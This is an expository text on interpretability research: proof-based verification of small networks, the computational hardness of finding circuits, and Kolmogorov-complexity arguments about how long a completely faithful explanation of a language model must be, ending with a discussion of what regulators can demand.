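Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used the method to test competing explanations in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their 100 networks learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. Other researchers had already published two accounts of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third that combined elements of both.

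Their proof compares each network with an idealised version that follows the new explanation exactly.

1. Find the idealised network's margin, the gap between its score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one. The explanation implies that this gap is the same for every input, so one run is enough.
2. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
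3. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

This proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The proof guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected these and found that many did not fit their explanation.

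A proof based on one of the earlier accounts gave no guarantee for any network. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that the account is false, because a tighter proof might have given one. But their method was better at telling correct accounts from incorrect ones than the interventions that other researchers had used to support this account. When Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that the account could not describe, the results still seemed to support the account.

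### Larger networks and looser guarantees

In both studies, people had to write the proof strategies by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate such proofs from a crosscoder, a type of sparse autoencoder that reconstructs many layers from one shared list of features. The proof bounds the error at each layer by taking the previous layer's bound, which may grow by a fixed factor, and adding the crosscoder's error at that layer. With current crosscoders, the final bound is too large to guarantee anything about a whole model, but it is informative within a single MLP layer.

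Part of the error comes from treating each neuron in the proof as if it responded only to its strongest feature. Training with a penalty on the other features can reduce this error. In one layer of a small story-writing model, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance with the penalty and 10% without it.

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case limits with estimates of what typically happens. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, adopted a related goal, described in *Competing with sampling*, of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this for wide, untrained networks with random weights. The method estimates the average output and doesn't guarantee a bound.

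Trained networks can be hard to explain even when they are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, offered as a challenge to anyone hoping to explain networks completely.

### The difficulty of finding and checking circuits

There may be no fast general method for finding small circuits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the problem of deciding whether an MLP has a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network. For a single input, this problem is NP-complete. We can check a proposed circuit by running it once, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

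Deciding whether there is a circuit that matches the network for every input is harder still. The additional "for every" puts the question in a higher class, called Σ₂ᵖ, just as alternating "for every" and "there is" produced higher levels of undecidable questions. Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty helps explain why circuits that look faithful in tests often fail on other inputs, as most of the sampling-based circuits did in Hadad and colleagues' first experiment.

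Finding a nearly smallest circuit is also hard. Unless standard conjectures in complexity theory are false, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks.

Quasi-minimal circuits for a single input are easy to find, however:

1. Put the neurons in any order and consider removing them one after another. The full network gives the right output, and the empty circuit does not.
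2. Test the circuit that remains halfway through. If it still works, continue with the second half of the removals. Otherwise, go back to the first half.
3. Keep halving until the removal of a single neuron separates a working circuit from a broken one. The working circuit is quasi-minimal.

With 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten tests, but the result may include hundreds of neurons that do nothing. If we apply the same procedure to the toy XOR network, removing parts in order from v₁ to v₆ and testing each circuit on all four inputs, it returns all six parts. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular circuit-finding methods may succeed largely because they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

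It can also be hard to check whether a network's output on one input survives the removal of any k or fewer neurons from a given group. This problem is coNP-complete. It is in coNP because one harmful removal proves that the answer is no. Small groups are manageable because the time grows exponentially only with the size of the group. This is why Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons.

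Ladner and Althoff note that verifying a property of a network over a continuous region is itself NP-hard, so Hadad and colleagues' method may have to solve a hard problem each time it tries to remove a component. These are worst-case results, though, and they don't rule out success on particular networks. Some runs did find a provably smallest circuit. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer, which could then be used to judge other circuits. They tested their own circuit-finding methods on transformers that had learned to follow known programs.

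## How long a complete explanation of a language model must be

When a researcher can't find a short explanation of a language model, the method may be poor, or no short explanation may exist. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that no short explanation can be completely faithful to a system that does complex tasks well. They prove a lower limit on the length of a completely faithful explanation, and this limit rises as the task becomes more complex and the system gets better at it.

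### The shortest equivalent program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it and halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of 10,000 ones in a row, which a one-line loop can print. The digits of π also have low complexity, because a short program can compute them. Most texts have no program much shorter than the text itself. There are 2ⁿ texts of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one text in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the text.

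A text's complexity can't be much more than its own length, since a program can contain the whole text and print it. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages.

A function's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any explanation with a lower complexity than its target differs from it on some input. If the two agreed on every input, the target's function would have a program shorter than its shortest one, which is impossible. The theorem's limit is the length of the shortest equivalent program, not the length of the target as written, so a perfect explanation can still be shorter than the target if it only removes padding.

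No algorithm can find the shortest equivalent of every program. If one could, and it used a fixed rule to choose among equally short programs, we could decide whether two programs are equivalent by applying it to both and checking whether the results are the same. But no algorithm can decide equivalence, even for programs that halt on every input.

No algorithm can compute the complexity of every text, either. Suppose a program F could. We could then write a program that goes through all texts in order, applies F to each, and prints the first with a complexity of at least a billion bits. If this program, including F, is shorter than a billion bits, we have a contradiction, because no program that short can print that text. If it isn't, we can replace "a billion" with a number larger than the program's length, since a bigger number adds only a few digits to the program.

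The next best thing to finding the shortest equivalent program would be a short list that includes it. In *On approximate decidability of minimal programs*, Teutsch and Zimand (2014) report that, given a single text, an algorithm can produce a fairly short list that includes a nearly shortest description of it. For programs that compute functions, they prove that in some programming languages any list guaranteed to include the shortest equivalent must sometimes be almost as long as a list of all programs up to the original one.

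Short equivalents may still exist, and people may find them, as Huang and colleagues' three-line replacement for 16 million lines suggests. Suzuki and Wang's result is about whether short equivalents exist at all.

### Perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every possible output. Suzuki and Wang measure its performance by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability of the correct output, so a lower perplexity is better. If a model gives the three words of a correct answer probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the whole answer has a probability of 1/64 and a perplexity of 64. (Researchers often quote the average per word, here the cube root of 64, or 4.)

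The base-2 logarithm of 64 is 6, so the log-perplexity is 6 bits. Encoding the answer also takes about 6 bits with a code that gives shorter codewords to outputs to which the model assigns higher probability.

### Four conditions that conflict

Suzuki and Wang prove that an AI system and its explanation can't meet all of these conditions:

- The environment is complex. The conditional complexity C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the correct output y when given the input x, and its average is high.
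- The system performs well, so its average log-perplexity is low.
- People can interpret the explanation, which requires it to be short.
- The explanation is completely faithful. A fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to calculate the system's probability for any output as precisely as we like.

The inequality behind this says that the average log-perplexity plus the average length of the explanation is at least the average conditional complexity, apart from small terms. In symbols, it is

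E[−log₂ Q(y | x)] + E[ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1)] + k ≥ E[C(y | x)].

Here Q(y | x) is the probability the system gives to the correct output, ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits, and E means the average over inputs and their correct outputs. The constant k depends on the interpreter and the programming language but not on the system. The inequality holds whether each input has its own explanation, covering only the system's behaviour on that input, or a single explanation covers every input.

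The proof builds a program that prints the correct output.

1. Use the interpreter and the explanation to calculate the system's probabilities for the input x.
2. Put all possible outputs in a fixed order and divide the numbers from 0 to 1 into intervals, each as wide as the probability of its output. A binary fraction inside y's interval identifies y. This takes about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits, and Suzuki and Wang's version needs at most four more. If the possible outputs are "yes", "no" and "maybe", with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, suitable codewords are 0, 10 and 11.
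3. Join a fixed decoding program, the explanation and the codeword for y. The decoder has to know where the explanation ends, and recording this takes about 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) bits.
4. The result is a program that prints y when given x, so it can't be shorter than C(y | x). Averaging over inputs gives the inequality.

For example, suppose the correct outputs have an average complexity of 10,000 bits, k is 1,000 bits, and each character of the explanation takes 7 bits. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity all the explanations have the same length.

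| System | Average log-perplexity | Shortest explanation the inequality allows |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 9,000 bits | No minimum |
| Fair | 4,000 bits | About 4,975 bits (711 characters) |
| Perfect | 0 bits | About 8,974 bits (1,282 characters) |

A perfect system needs no codeword to correct its guesses, so its explanation must contain nearly all the information in the answer that is not in the question.

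### The limit for a 300-word answer

For answers of ordinary length, the inequality sets only a low minimum on the length of an explanation. An answer of 300 words has about 1,680 characters, counting 4.6 letters and a space per word. At 7 bits per character it takes up 11,760 bits, so its complexity can't be much higher than that. Even if a system always gives the right answer, the inequality can't require an explanation longer than about 300 words. For one question, an explanation of about that length can consist of the instruction "output the following text" followed by the answer.

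The requirement is lower still for a realistic model, which is never certain of a whole answer. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) estimates the average log-perplexity of English text at 2.56 nats per token, or about 3.7 bits, and finds this consistent with the older estimate of 1 bit per character. At that rate, the answer's log-perplexity is about 1,680 bits, which leaves at most about 10,000 bits, or 260 words, for the explanation.

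A book of 80,000 words has about 3.1 million bits, more than 260 times the most the inequality could require here, so the inequality doesn't exclude an explanation the size of a book, or even one that fits on a page. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading day and night could read about 4 billion bits in a year. That is too few to cover the 16 billion bits of weights in a model with a billion parameters, but more than 300,000 times the most the inequality could require for this answer.

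The constant k weakens the result further if the explanation is in ordinary English. The interpreter then has to turn English into exact probabilities, and the programs that understand English best are themselves language models, with billions of bits of weights. If k is that large, the inequality places no constraint on a 300-word answer. An interpreter could even contain the target model, and then an empty explanation would count as completely faithful. The inequality is therefore informative only if the interpreter is small, which in practice means that the explanation is in a formal language. Human readers also already know a great deal, so short explanations are more useful to them than to a small interpreter.

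### Complex outputs from a simple rule

The environment may also look complex only because it is random. Sequences of 1,000 fair coin tosses, for example, have an average complexity of about 1,000 bits. The best possible predictor gives every sequence the same probability, so "every toss is fifty-fifty" is a short and completely faithful explanation of that predictor.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the system's log-perplexity is also 1,000 bits. But it shows that "good performance" has to mean low absolute perplexity, which even the best possible system can't achieve in some environments. Writing is also partly unpredictable. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that language models need noticeably more bits per character for poems than for Wikipedia articles, perhaps partly because a poem can continue in more ways.

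The inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the shortest program that computes the environment's probabilities. The average log-perplexity is at least the entropy of the environment, which measures how unpredictable the correct output is. According to *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), the average complexity of the outputs exceeds this entropy by at most about the complexity of the probability distribution, which is the length of that shortest program.

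Suzuki and Wang discuss this problem and give an example in which the inequality does require a long explanation. The only possible output is a fixed text of very high complexity. Its entropy is 0 because the output is certain, but a good system must encode the whole text, and so must any explanation from which we can recover the system's probabilities. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses a similar example and points out that the distribution itself is then complex. The example proves that the gap between complexity and entropy can be as large as we like, but not how large it is for questions people ask a chatbot.

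### Many answers at once

Applying the same argument to many questions together gives a stronger limit. Suppose a system correctly answers a million yes-or-no questions whose answers are as unrelated as coin tosses. Each answer has a complexity of at most about one bit, so the inequality allows an explanation for one question to be very short. But if we treat the list of questions as a single input and the list of answers as a single output, the output almost certainly has a complexity of nearly a million bits. The system assigns probability 1 to every answer, which makes its log-perplexity 0, so a single explanation covering all the questions needs nearly a million bits, or about 25,000 words.

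*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) provides measurements we can use in this way. The team trained small transformers on random sequences, which contain nothing to learn except the sequences themselves, and measured how many bits the networks memorised. GPT-type networks could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. One with 6.86 million parameters, trained with 16-bit numbers, stored about 25 million bits.

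Random data almost certainly can't be compressed, so any completely faithful explanation of that network also needs about 25 million bits, again assuming a small interpreter. That is about the length of eight books, and more than a fifth of the length of the network's weights.

If a language model with a billion parameters stored unrelated facts at the same rate, a complete explanation would fill more than a thousand books. But real text has patterns. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on it memorise until their capacity is full, then begin to replace particular details with general patterns, which may have short descriptions. So nobody knows how much of a real model's content is incompressible. Still, a model that can reproduce many facts that can't be worked out from one another has to store them, and so does every equivalent program. This seems a better reason than the limit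 for a single answer to expect complete explanations of language models to be long.

### Long explanations that people consult in parts

Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as a necessary condition for interpretability. They consider the objection that a long explanation may be easy to understand if it is regular, such as the characters 01 repeated a million times. They reply that any regular explanation has a short equivalent (for the repeated 01, a program with one loop), so if no short explanation exists, no long but regular one exists either.

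That reply is correct, but it doesn't cover explanations that are long because they contain many separate facts. A telephone directory has no short equivalent, yet anyone can understand how it works and look up a number without reading or remembering the rest. Programmers treat software with millions of lines similarly, reading a module when they need it and relying on descriptions of the others. An explanation of a language model might likewise have a short account of its general methods and a huge, well-organised appendix of facts. The total length of such an explanation matters less than how much of it a reader needs for a typical question.

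A model's content may not divide into parts that a reader can understand separately, because a change in one part of a network may affect all the others. Some questions are also about the whole explanation. To be sure that no two people in a directory share a number, a reader has to check every entry, and to be sure that a model never gives a certain kind of advice, a reader may have to check every part that could produce it. A computer can help with such checks if the explanation is in a formal language.

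A short program isn't always easy to understand. The Collatz loop takes only a few lines, but no one has proved whether it halts for every positive integer. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so a very short equivalent program might take too long to run in practice. Suzuki and Wang suggest studying running time in future work, because transformers use the same parameters many times.

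### Should regulators assume that explanations are incomplete?

Suzuki and Wang conclude that most users of AI can't simplify the environment or give up performance or interpretability, so they should give up complete faithfulness. They recommend that researchers explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and that those governing AI assume explanations will always be incomplete. Rao similarly concludes that no regulations can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error.

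For today's large language models this is sensible advice, because nobody has a complete and readable explanation of one. But "always" is stronger than the mathematics supports. Rao's result depends on the systems being unrestricted. Some possible systems are too complex to have short explanations, but a particular useful system may not be. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can realistically calculate the complexity of an environment like ordinary conversation. They hypothesize that no short program could perform well in such an environment, based on the failure of text generation before large models. This hypothesis would also be hard to prove. Grünwald and Vitányi show that although most texts are nearly incompressible, any sound proof system can prove this for only finitely many of them.

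An incomplete explanation can also be accurate. "This program never approves a loan to anyone under 18" leaves out almost everything about how the program makes decisions, but it can be true for every applicant. The inequality doesn't apply to statements like this, because they don't determine all of the system's probabilities. Despite Rice's theorem, somebody can still prove such a statement for a particular program. A regulator could therefore demand exact answers to a few important questions, and a proven limit on the error wherever an explanation is only approximate, as with the replacement networks for layers of language models. However, somebody has to choose the questions, and they may not ask about the harmful behaviour.

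The alternative is to use a simpler system, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. Suzuki and Wang accept this where some loss of performance is tolerable, and one of their proofs suggests that the loss may be small. They construct an environment whose probabilities follow a simple rule, except that one output's probability is raised slightly and another's is lowered slightly. The output with the raised probability is so complex that any exact description of the environment must be very long. A system that follows only the simple rule has a short and completely faithful explanation, and its average log-perplexity can be as close as we like to the best possible.

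The average doesn't show where the simple system goes wrong, though. A medical program that ignored every rare disease might do only slightly worse on average, but its mistakes would all affect patients with those diseases.
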